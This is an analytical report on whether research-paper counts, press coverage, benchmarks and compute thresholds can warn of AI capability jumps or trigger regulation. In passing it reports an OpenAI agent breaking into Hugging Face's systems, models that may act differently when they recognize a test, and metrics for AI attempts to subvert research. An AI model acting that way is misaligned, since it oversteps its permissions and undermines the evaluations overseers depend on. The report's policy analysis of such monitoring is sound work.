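A model should score 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced this method, which uses software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the available scores. The calculation does not use release dates, but the paper found that capability rose in a roughly straight line over time. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

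The effect of a 10-point gap on scores depends on the benchmark's slope. If one model is 5 points below a benchmark's difficulty and another is 5 points above it, the formula predicts scores of 26% and 74% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. On WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks with a slope of 0.08, it predicts 40% and 60%.

Another conversion uses the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. By that rule, the strongest model available could handle tasks about four times as long as the median paper's model could. The rule is rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that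 Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks only by using a scale without a unit that people can interpret.

The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and they choose which scores to publish, though Epoch adds tests of its own. The index is probably still accurate enough to compare one generation of models with the next. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated their analysis with two other scales, one based on users' votes between chatbots, and the median paper was behind the frontier on both.

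### Dates that few papers state

Finding the strongest model available at the time of a test requires knowing the test date. Only 877 of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process gave one. For the others, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption.

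| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption (only the 746 papers with a usable stated date) | 3.52 |

The gap is positive in every row, so its direction is well established, but its size is uncertain. The 3.52 points may be closer to the truth for all papers if most researchers run their tests about a year before publication. But researchers who record the date of a test may be more careful to pick a strong model. They also don't represent the field evenly, since 28% of the medical papers included a test date and only 5% of the coding papers did. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counts as an early version of GPT-3.5. Guessing the version from the paper's date instead lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01.

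The first row of the table, which sets the delay to zero, matters most for anyone who uses papers as a signal. Readers see a result when it is published, not when the experiment was run, so they face a gap of roughly 15 points.

A gap measured in points can widen even if researchers are not getting slower, because scores are rising faster. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score among conventional models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and first appeared in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. A constant nine-month delay would produce a gap of 4.5 points at the old rate and 10.5 at the new one.

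The delay also seems to have grown when measured in months. In April 2023 the average new paper used a model about 8 points below the frontier, roughly level with GPT-3.5, which GPT-4 had overtaken a month earlier. By April 2026 the gap was about 22 points. The best public model scored about 159 and the average paper's model about 136, a level the frontier had reached 19 months earlier, in September 2024. This average combines papers that used recent models with papers that used very old ones. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the most common main model in papers from early 2026, and about one paper in twenty that year still relied on GPT-3.5 or something older.

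These papers could mislead a reader who sees only the abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. The audit found no reliable difference in model strength between papers with negative conclusions and those with positive ones. Its results are limited because a language model read the abstracts, the search probably caught only about 60% of the relevant papers, and nobody reran the experiments on newer models to see whether the conclusions would change.

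### Forty-five times as many papers

Papers on language models in medicine have multiplied since 2023, but they lag further behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found 52 publications on language models in healthcare in the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026, a 45-fold increase. The average time from the release of the newest model each study named to the study's publication rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months).

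Some of this increase was bound to happen. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so studies of it could not yet be far behind. An abandoned model also ages by one quarter every quarter, even if researchers' habits don't change. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the average delay would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023. Researchers avoided a little over half of that increase by moving to newer models.

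Randomized trials were the most rigorous studies and also the slowest. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. This difference disappeared among studies of models that developers were still updating, although only 22 trials fell into that group. The time trials need for approval, recruiting patients and peer review therefore may not explain the gap. Trials also tested discontinued models more often (62%, compared with 16% of preprints). Researchers may choose such models because they are cheap or familiar, but the data don't show why.

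The growth in medical papers therefore clearly lagged technical progress. An investor could have learned from it that doctors and medical researchers were taking an interest in language models, but nothing about what the next model could do and little about the current one.

### One test from March to November

ARC-AGI-3 shows what such a delay can mean. It is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, published on 25 March 2026 by ARC Prize, the non-profit that made the test, reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%.

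The test scores an agent by squaring the ratio of a person's step count to the agent's. An agent that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 earns 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. At 20 steps, it would earn 25%. Squaring therefore hides early improvement and makes later improvement look sudden.

The table shows scores for some leading models. The standard setup gives every model the same basic software. The adapted setup lets a model use features its developer built, such as keeping its private reasoning from one move to the next.

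| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four frontier models | 0.37% | not tested |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | no figure |

The summer figures come from The Decoder for the standard setup and from OpenAI for the adapted one. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

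If a research team had tested GPT-5.4 in late March, found that it could hardly play, and published the result six months later, the finding would still have been correct for GPT-5.4. But an abstract that concluded "AI cannot explore unfamiliar environments" would have been out of date when it appeared, because a newer model had reached 62.7% on the same test by the end of September.

A six-month delay is not long in this literature. Gabashvili's median time from a model's release to a preprint is 218 days. At that pace, a typical preprint about GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, would appear in early October. With the median delays for journal articles added, a typical article would appear in May 2027.

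The September results also show how much scores depend on test settings. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at a low one. Two teams could therefore test the same model in the same week and publish very different results, and readers could explain the difference only if both teams reported their settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that just 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on.

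### Why the counts came loose

Paper counts were never a precise guide to AI's progress, but at least three changes since 2023 have made them worse.

First, the leading developers disclose less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, including training data and computing power. According to the 2026 AI Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, the average fell from 58 to 40 between the last two editions. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI. The score also measures documentation rather than research papers, so it is only indirect evidence that companies publish less. Still, one would expect a fall from firms that compete on methods. They are less secretive than the fission researchers were in the 1940s, because they still sell their models and anyone can test them.

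The strongest models now exist for some time before outsiders can test them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it could find and exploit software flaws. On 9 June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Epoch's list of record-setting models omits Mythos Preview, going from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Claude Fable 5 in June. Any index of public models will miss such periods, so the gaps that Gringras and Salahshoor report are smaller than the gap to the best model in existence.

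Developers can track this hidden frontier themselves. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by an outside writer, Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The best series for a lead-lag analysis may therefore be held by the companies and unavailable to outside analysts.

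The third change is that researchers use language models to help write papers. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked about 2.1 million preprints for signs of this help. Researchers who started using a language model then posted between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Among papers written with a language model's help, complex writing was a sign of weaker research, though it had previously been a sign of good research. The estimated increases in output could be too high, since AI-detection software makes mistakes and some researchers may have turned to a language model because they already had more to write up.

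Even a modest effect would distort the counts. If 1,000 researchers each wrote two papers a year, and half of them started using a tool that raised their output by 40%, the total would rise by 20%, from 2,000 papers to 2,400, without any new researchers or necessarily any new ideas. The rise would follow an advance in AI, because the tool has to exist first. It would also appear in subjects unrelated to AI, so dividing by the total number of papers would remove some of it, but would remove all of it only if every field took up the tool at the same rate.

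Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, grew from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. Some of that growth must come from more people working on AI, but nobody knows how much comes from faster writing. Moderation rules can also change paper counts. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting survey and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them, because language models had made such papers so easy to produce. An analyst unaware of the rule might mistake a slower rise in preprints for a loss of interest in AI.

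Counting mentions of a model name instead of papers can also mislead. In the first quarter of 2023, one model family accounted for 72% of model mentions in the medical papers that Bin Tareaf and colleagues studied. By mid-2026 the papers mentioned 37 families, and the most popular had 25% of the mentions. Someone tracking only the first family would have seen its share fall sharply while the subject grew rapidly, much as the word "backpropagation" disappeared from abstracts when the method was widely used.

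### Press mood and measured progress

The clearest recent case of press mood diverging from capability came in the summer of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many commentators found it disappointing. That month the New Yorker published Cal Newport's essay *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Gartner had just placed generative AI in the trough of disillusionment on its 2025 chart.

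The measurements looked quite different. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, almost exactly the 150.07 that the trend line for reasoning models gives for that date. METR estimated its time horizon at a little over two hours, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 in April. Epoch's rule of thumb would predict about that increase from the 3-point gap between the two models.

Epoch fitted the trend line with hindsight, using models released up to June 2026. In August 2025, nobody could have been sure that the trend would continue, but it did. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 ten months later, a gain of more than 12 points, at a slightly faster rate than before. An investor who sold AI shares in August 2025 because they thought progress had stalled would have been wrong about the progress, though not necessarily about the shares.

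Part of the explanation may be that companies now release models so often. Six models set a new record on the index between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, with an average gain of under 2 points. Each step was probably too small to impress a journalist who had used the previous model a month earlier. GPT-5 was nearly 24 points above the original GPT-4, but most readers had already seen several models in between. The users who complained loudest about GPT-5 were often upset that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they liked, rather than disappointed by GPT-5's capability.

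The press also missed a change in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. The two estimates differ in date and size, so the exact turning point is uncertain. In June 2024, just as the measured pace was picking up, Gartner judged that generative AI was past its peak. Epoch could not have identified the change at the time either, because its estimate used models released up to December 2025, more than a year and a half after the change.

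The tone of press coverage also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to rate the tone of 12,924 articles published by 12 English-language news organizations between January 2022 and September 2024. About a third of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But about 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative. Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution about AI reflects the general negativity of North American news. AI technology was largely the same everywhere, so an analyst who used tone as a sign of progress would have reached different conclusions in Toronto and Delhi. The articles predate GPT-5, so they can't show whether the same negativity explains the tone of coverage in 2025.

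In 2026 headlines and measurements again diverged over ARC-AGI-3. In March eWeek reported that every model failed the test, which was accurate but out of date within a few months. In September The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its claims about human-level AI on the 99.9% score, which needed an adapted setup, rather than the 62.7% from the standard one. The criticism was fair, but a reader who stopped at the headline could have missed that 62.7% was eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's best standard score from that summer. ARC Prize, which published both figures, described the model as a "noticeable step-function change" in capability.

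The index showed little sign that a jump was coming. No new model beat the record between Claude Fable 5 in June and mid-August, and the frontier slipped about 2 points below its trend. In August 2026, a few weeks before GPT-6 Astra, someone following either the headlines or the index might have concluded that progress was slowing.

### Publications that did give early notice

The typical paper lags, but some are much quicker. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 17.2% of papers tested the strongest model available at the time. The median gap was only about 3 points in scientific reasoning but more than 12 in education. Someone who read only recent preprints on scientific reasoning would have had a reasonably current view, though no advance notice of the next model.

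A few documents did anticipate later progress. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published by OpenAI researchers in May 2023, showed that a model solved more mathematics problems when training rewarded each correct step of its reasoning instead of only the final answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning models sixteen months later, and capability has since risen more than twice as fast as it did among conventional models. OpenAI has not said how much of the method those models use, so the paper may be a sign of what the company was working on rather than the source of the advance. A specialist might have picked it out from the thousands of papers on language models that year, as a Go expert might have noticed the two papers of December 2014, but it would not have noticeably changed any count.

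Company announcements gave shorter warnings. Anthropic described Mythos Preview about two months before the public could use a comparable model. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. GPT-6 Astra, with its large gain on ARC-AGI-3, followed about four months later. It is not publicly known whether the two models are related, but the announcement was good evidence that OpenAI had a model much stronger than its products.

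However, companies choose what to announce and have commercial reasons to make unreleased models sound impressive. These two announcements look reliable because outsiders can check a mathematical proof and Anthropic let other organizations use its model. A claim with neither kind of support would deserve less trust, as the carmakers' promises of hydrogen cars in 2004 did.

ARC Prize argues for benchmarks instead, writing that its earlier tests "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents. It has an interest in this claim, and benchmark scores measure capability rather than attention, but its competition allows a small comparison of the two. ARC Prize received 90 papers in 2025, up from 47 in 2024, while the number of competition entries stayed near 15,000. The best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test,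 rose from 3% in May 2025 to 37.6% by the time the competition results came out. Papers and scores rose together, so the papers at best coincided with the progress. The number of entries did not reflect it, and the most capable systems came from companies that had not entered the competition.

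## Could these signals trigger AI rules?

A trigger fixed in advance saves time arguing about whether to act, which helps because AI moves so fast. But any flaw in the measurement carries over into the policy. The main AI rules in force in December 2026 rely on computing power, revenue and capability tests, not on counts of papers, headlines or job postings. Whether rules should also use these counts depends on what a trigger has to do.

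### What a trigger needs

The signal has to move early enough for a regulator to get the data, check them and put a measure in place. For example, if the data arrive after twelve months, checking takes two and the measure takes six, then even with a signal that leads progress by eighteen months, the measure would take effect two months too late. A twelve-month wait for data is realistic for yearly paper counts, and capability can change faster than that, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did between March and September 2026.

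False alarms have to be rare, or at least do little harm. Each one takes up the regulator's staff time and may cause a firm delays or lost sales. If a regulator restricts several harmless technologies, people may also ignore its warnings about a dangerous one.

A signal that triggers rules must be hard for the people affected to change without also changing what it measures. A developer cannot easily train a large model without using a lot of computing power, but it can do a lot of research without publishing a paper.

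Finally, the signal needs a clear link to harm, and attention signals are only loosely linked to it. They measure activity across a field, while a rule has to bind a particular firm or model, so a surge of papers on software agents would not show which developer should do what. The counts also don't separate dangerous work from harmless work. The recent surge of medical papers on language models, for example, would have been a poor reason to restrict anything.

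### Scoring an alarm

Economists met the same problem with currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed watching a range of economic series and treating an unusual value in any of them as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. An International Monetary Fund study, *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999), explained the method step by step and tested it on later crises.

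The method defines a crisis as a month when a weighted average of the monthly falls in a country's exchange rate and currency reserves exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. Kaminsky and colleagues then chose 15 monthly indicators and gave each a threshold, set as a percentile of each country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is 80, for example, the indicator sends a signal whenever a country's credit growth is in the top 20% of its own history. An analyst could do the same with papers by flagging a topic when growth in its paper count is in the top 20% of that topic's history.

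Every month then falls into one of four cells.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (miss) | D (correct silence) |

The score is the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

The ratio divides the share of quiet months with a false alarm by the share of months before a crisis with a correct alarm. An indicator that goes off at random scores about 1, and lower is better. Each indicator uses the threshold that gives it the lowest ratio. In Berg and Pattillo's data for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995, the best indicator was an exchange rate far from its trend, with a ratio of 0.25. Export growth scored 0.60. Growth in share prices scored 1.59, which is worse than a random signal. Eight of the 15 indicators were informative.

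The ratio also shows how much an alarm should change someone's mind:

odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

A ratio of 0.25 therefore multiplies the odds by four. Berg and Pattillo report that a signal from the exchange rate raised the probability of a crisis by 29 percentage points. Together with the ratio, this implies that the probability rose from about 18% to 47%, so a little under half of the signals were followed by a crisis.

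Those figures come from the same data used to set the thresholds. Berg and Pattillo tested how the method would have performed for someone using it in April 1997, just before the Asian financial crisis. They combined the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis, giving more weight to those with lower ratios, and counted an alarm whenever that probability passed 25%. The 460 monthly readings produced 83 alarms, of which 52 (63%) were false. The alarms covered only 31 of the 122 readings that came before a crisis. By the formula above, the ratio was about 0.61, far worse than those of the best indicators in the earlier data.

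The alarms were still better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of them, compared with 24% of the readings without an alarm. The method was also somewhat better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis would happen. Its estimates explained 28% of the variation in how countries ranked by the severity of their crises in 1997. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a Federal Reserve paper by Edison, likewise found that the approach anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

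Unlike analysts of AI, economists had monthly figures, a numerical definition of a crisis and about 70 past crises to learn from. They still had to wait 24 months before they could call an alarm false, so the thresholds in a test dated April 1997 could use data only up to April 1995. An AI alarm raised in December 2024 with the same window could be scored only now, after several generations of models and a large change in how papers relate to progress.

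### Five jumps among a hundred technologies

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator watches 100 technologies, 5 of which will jump in capability within two years. An alarm based on papers correctly flags 4 of those 5 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 95.

| | Will jump | Will not jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| No alarm | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

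The alarm goes off for 80% of the technologies that will jump and 20% of those that will not, so its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.25, the same as that of the exchange-rate signal, the best currency indicator. Yet only 4 of the 23 alarms, or 17%, are right, while the exchange-rate signal was right almost half the time. The difference comes from the base rate. Roughly 18% of the months in the currency data came before a crisis, while only 5% of these technologies will jump. An alarm multiplies the odds by four in both cases, but the odds of a jump are much lower to begin with.

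The ratio doesn't measure timing either. A surge of papers often follows an advance, as it did with superconductors in 1987, so two of the four correct alarms could go off only after the capability has changed.

| | All four alarms in time | Two of the four too late |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that give a real warning | 4 of 23 (17%) | 2 of 23 (9%) |
| Jumps with a warning | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio, counting only timely alarms | 0.25 | 0.50 |
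| Chance of doing as well by flagging 23 technologies at random | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 3 |

The regulator has a weak but useful tool if all four correct alarms come in time. If two of them come late, 21 of the 23 alarms are useless as warnings, and choosing at random would do at least as well about a third of the time. A study that scored the alarms without checking their dates would still report a ratio of 0.25.

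A low ratio can also come from an alarm that rarely goes off. If the regulator raised the threshold until the alarm caught only 1 of the 5 jumps and wrongly flagged 1 of the 95, the ratio would improve to 0.05, but the alarm would miss four jumps. Berg and Pattillo saw this pattern in real data. When they raised the cutoff from 25% to 50%, five of the six alarms were correct, but the method missed 117 of the 122 readings that came before a crisis. The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether missed jumps or false alarms do more harm, which a single score cannot show.

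False alarms also take up staff time. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If six people spent three months on a full evaluation for each of the 23 alarms, the work would take 34.5 person-years, nearly the unit's full capacity for a year. If two people instead spent a week reading about each alarm, all 23 would take about one person's working year.

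### What happens when the trigger is public

A rule that binds companies has to be public, and a public trigger changes the behaviour it measures. Berg and Pattillo note that a warning system that works at first might stop working once it is published. Governments may react to the signal and prevent the crisis, which makes a correct alarm look false. Investors may also watch the indicator so closely that a bad reading causes a crisis.

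The easiest way for developers to avoid a rule triggered by attention signals would be to withhold whatever the rule counts. If a certain number of papers on self-improving AI triggered an inspection, a developer could publish fewer papers, delay them or describe the same work in other words. If job postings for robotics engineers were the trigger, it could recruit privately or advertise for "hardware specialists". The rule would then lose its signal, and outside researchers would no longer see the papers, some of which would be about safety. No AI rule has used a trigger of this kind, so there is no direct evidence of how far companies would go. But American physicists kept fission results out of journals when they had a strong reason to, and AI developers already disclose less than they used to.

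Other people would want to set off the trigger. A campaign group could place stories to raise a count of press coverage, and a company could raise the counts for a rival's specialty to help bring regulation on it. Language models have made papers much easier to write, so a few people could push a topic with 480 papers a quarter past a threshold of 500. Nobody can push a rival over a computing-power threshold this way. Public alarm can also raise a count without anyone intending it, just as news coverage seems to have inflated Google Flu Trends' estimates.

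Press attention already affects regulators without a formal trigger, though it is hard to say how much. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident made news worldwide. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been recently, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission would have had good reason to ask even without press coverage, so the timing doesn't prove that headlines prompted the questions. The newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also describes European officials renewing their push for a global agreement after US elections in which voters' worries about AI played a part. In both cases attention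 was followed by questions or talks, which are easy to drop if the worry proves mistaken.

### Computing power as a trigger

The most common trigger in AI law is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 of these operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows this threshold still in place on 27 July 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of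 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

One strength of a compute threshold as an early warning is that the computation comes before the model it produces. A developer planning a very large training run may know months ahead that it will pass the threshold. Of the triggers now in law, this one could probably give the most notice.

Its weaknesses come from using a fixed number while training computation keeps growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training computation for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, increasing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only a handful of frontier models soon covers many ordinary ones. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would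 probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission can do so without a new law. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold a year earlier to lighten the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

Meanwhile, better methods let developers get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a hypothetical rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations at the start would need only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, well below the threshold. So a fixed threshold wrongly flags more ordinary large models over time and misses more small models that are capable.

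Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds also ignore computation after training, although a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. In his illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take 10^24 in another that compensates with more computation in use. The effect can be large, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores at low and high reasoning settings showed. Ansari concludes that the thresholds are a useful first screen but are not enough on their own.

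Regulators also have to trust the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction it examined can independently check the computation that developers report. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers including Stuart Russell ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify such claims.

California's law, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Revenue lags capability, so a new company could train one of the world's strongest models and face only the lighter duties until its revenue caught up. Legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million, left out models below the computing threshold and removed the attorney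 general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The state's technology department must review the definitions each year, but changing them would probably require a new law. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future.

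The duties these triggers bring are fairly mild. In California, a large developer has to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and if the Commission has designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Since lawmakers have attached modest, partly reversible duties to a signal that measures a real input, it would be odd to attach heavier ones to a count of headlines.

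EU law contains one trigger that resembles an attention signal. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on criteria in *Annex XIII* of the AI Act. These include the number of registered users, and a model counts as having a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. User counts measure adoption, so they lag capability. But unlike press coverage, they are linked to harm, because a fault in a widely used model affects more people.

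### Capability thresholds and promises to pause

Several AI developers have safety frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The safeguards usually depend on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, or on evidence that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. These measures are much more closely linked to harm than computation is. But a developer can test a model only once it exists, so crossing a capability threshold coincides with the technical advance and gives early warning only of the harm that might follow.

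The length of that notice depends on how often the developer tests and what it does with the model in the meantime. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and that some of the best-known recent incidents involved models the public could not yet use. Rules that apply only at release would have come too late for those incidents.

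Tests also become less useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). A test that every new model passes can no longer show how far past the threshold the latest one is. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Setting a threshold a little below the dangerous level would give some lead time but cause more false alarms.

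The developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether to act on the result. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that pauses alone takes all the losses, while its rivals may reach the same capability soon afterwards, so the commitments were always likely to come under strain. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the whole industry must slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law that would let companies coordinate on safety. This is consistent with a belief that a pause works only if competitors join it. As the February decision illustrates, even an accurate trigger achieves little if the developer can cancel the response.

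### Artificial canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a three-step method for finding early warning signs in AI research, meaning advances that would make many later ones possible. The title refers to the canaries coal miners carried because the birds reacted to poisonous air before people did.

1. Choose an event of concern and ask experts from different fields what still stands in its way. Each obstacle becomes a milestone.
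2. Bring the experts together to draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second.
3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and the bottlenecks that later milestones cannot avoid. These are the canaries.

One of their examples is voter manipulation. People who run online influence campaigns might report that targets stop talking once they realize they are chatting with a program. The quality of automated conversation would then be a bottleneck, and experts in language technology could map the advances that would improve it. The other example is AI that performs as well as an average adult on the abilities that economically useful work requires. For this one, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about the limits of the methods of the time, but drew the map themselves. The map had three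 candidate canaries: building abstract representations that a system can recombine, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things it cannot see.

This is a better basis for early warning than counting papers because it gives a reason why one event should come before another. Sudden rises in papers about dogs and about machine memory look alike in a count, but only machine memory would have arrows leading to something that matters. Cremer and Whittlestone also suggest automatically flagging new publications about each canary, which would narrow a search through thousands of papers to a few topics.

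The method has serious limits, many of which Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge. The experts may draw the arrows wrongly, and the map is less reliable when the event is vague. A good map might also speed up the research it is meant to monitor by showing what to solve next. The method assumes that some time passes between a canary and the event, but a single advance could unlock the remaining steps very quickly. And because someone has to choose the event in advance, the method offers no protection against a danger that nobody has thought of.

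The map would also be hard to turn into a trigger. "Flexible memory" has no score, so two regulators could disagree for years about whether a model had it. Although language models have improved enormously since 2021, it would be difficult to put a date on any of the three canaries even in hindsight. Nor can anyone calculate a noise-to-signal ratio, because there are no past cases in which to count hits and misses. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that it is better to put slightly too much effort into watching false canaries than to miss a real one. That is reasonable for deciding what to watch, but much less so for deciding when to stop someone's work.

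### Watching AI do AI research

Most recent proposals concern the point at which AI does much of the work of improving AI. Progress might then speed up sharply, so an early signal would be very useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that no real-time indicators exist that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability. It suggests starting with figures that developers could collect themselves, such as the share of code changes that AI agents write, the number and length of the experiments they run, and their error rates.

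Chan and colleagues propose 14 such metrics and assess what each would take. The table shows five of them.

| Metric | What it might show | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could take over more of the work | More tests of tasks other than programming |
| Number and seniority of human researchers | Fewer people may mean more automation | Someone has to gather existing data |
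| How a company divides its computing power | More use of its own models may mean that they do more research | Developers need a way to classify the uses |
| Computing as a share of research spending | A rising share may mean machines are replacing staff | Companies have to calculate and report it |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | The need for supervision is growing | A definition, and a system to detect attempts |

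Of these metrics, the number of researchers is the closest to an attention signal, because outsiders could estimate it from public sources. But it is as ambiguous as a count of research job postings, because either can fall when a company loses interest or when AI takes over the work. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They also suggest that companies report the more sensitive ones to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

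Chan and colleagues describe scores on research tasks as a leading indicator, while Bodkin and colleagues call the metrics lagging proxies. Both can be right, because a high score comes after the model has acquired the ability but before a company hands over its research to AI. The figures already published mostly describe what companies have handed over. For example, Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task while a person supervised.

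A number like 26% is not enough to decide when to act, and Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its metrics would trigger limits. Some researchers doubt that a useful value exists. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of them objected to precise limits: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The manipulation problem applies here too, because a company told to keep the share of AI-written code below 90% could meet the target without making its research any easier to supervise.

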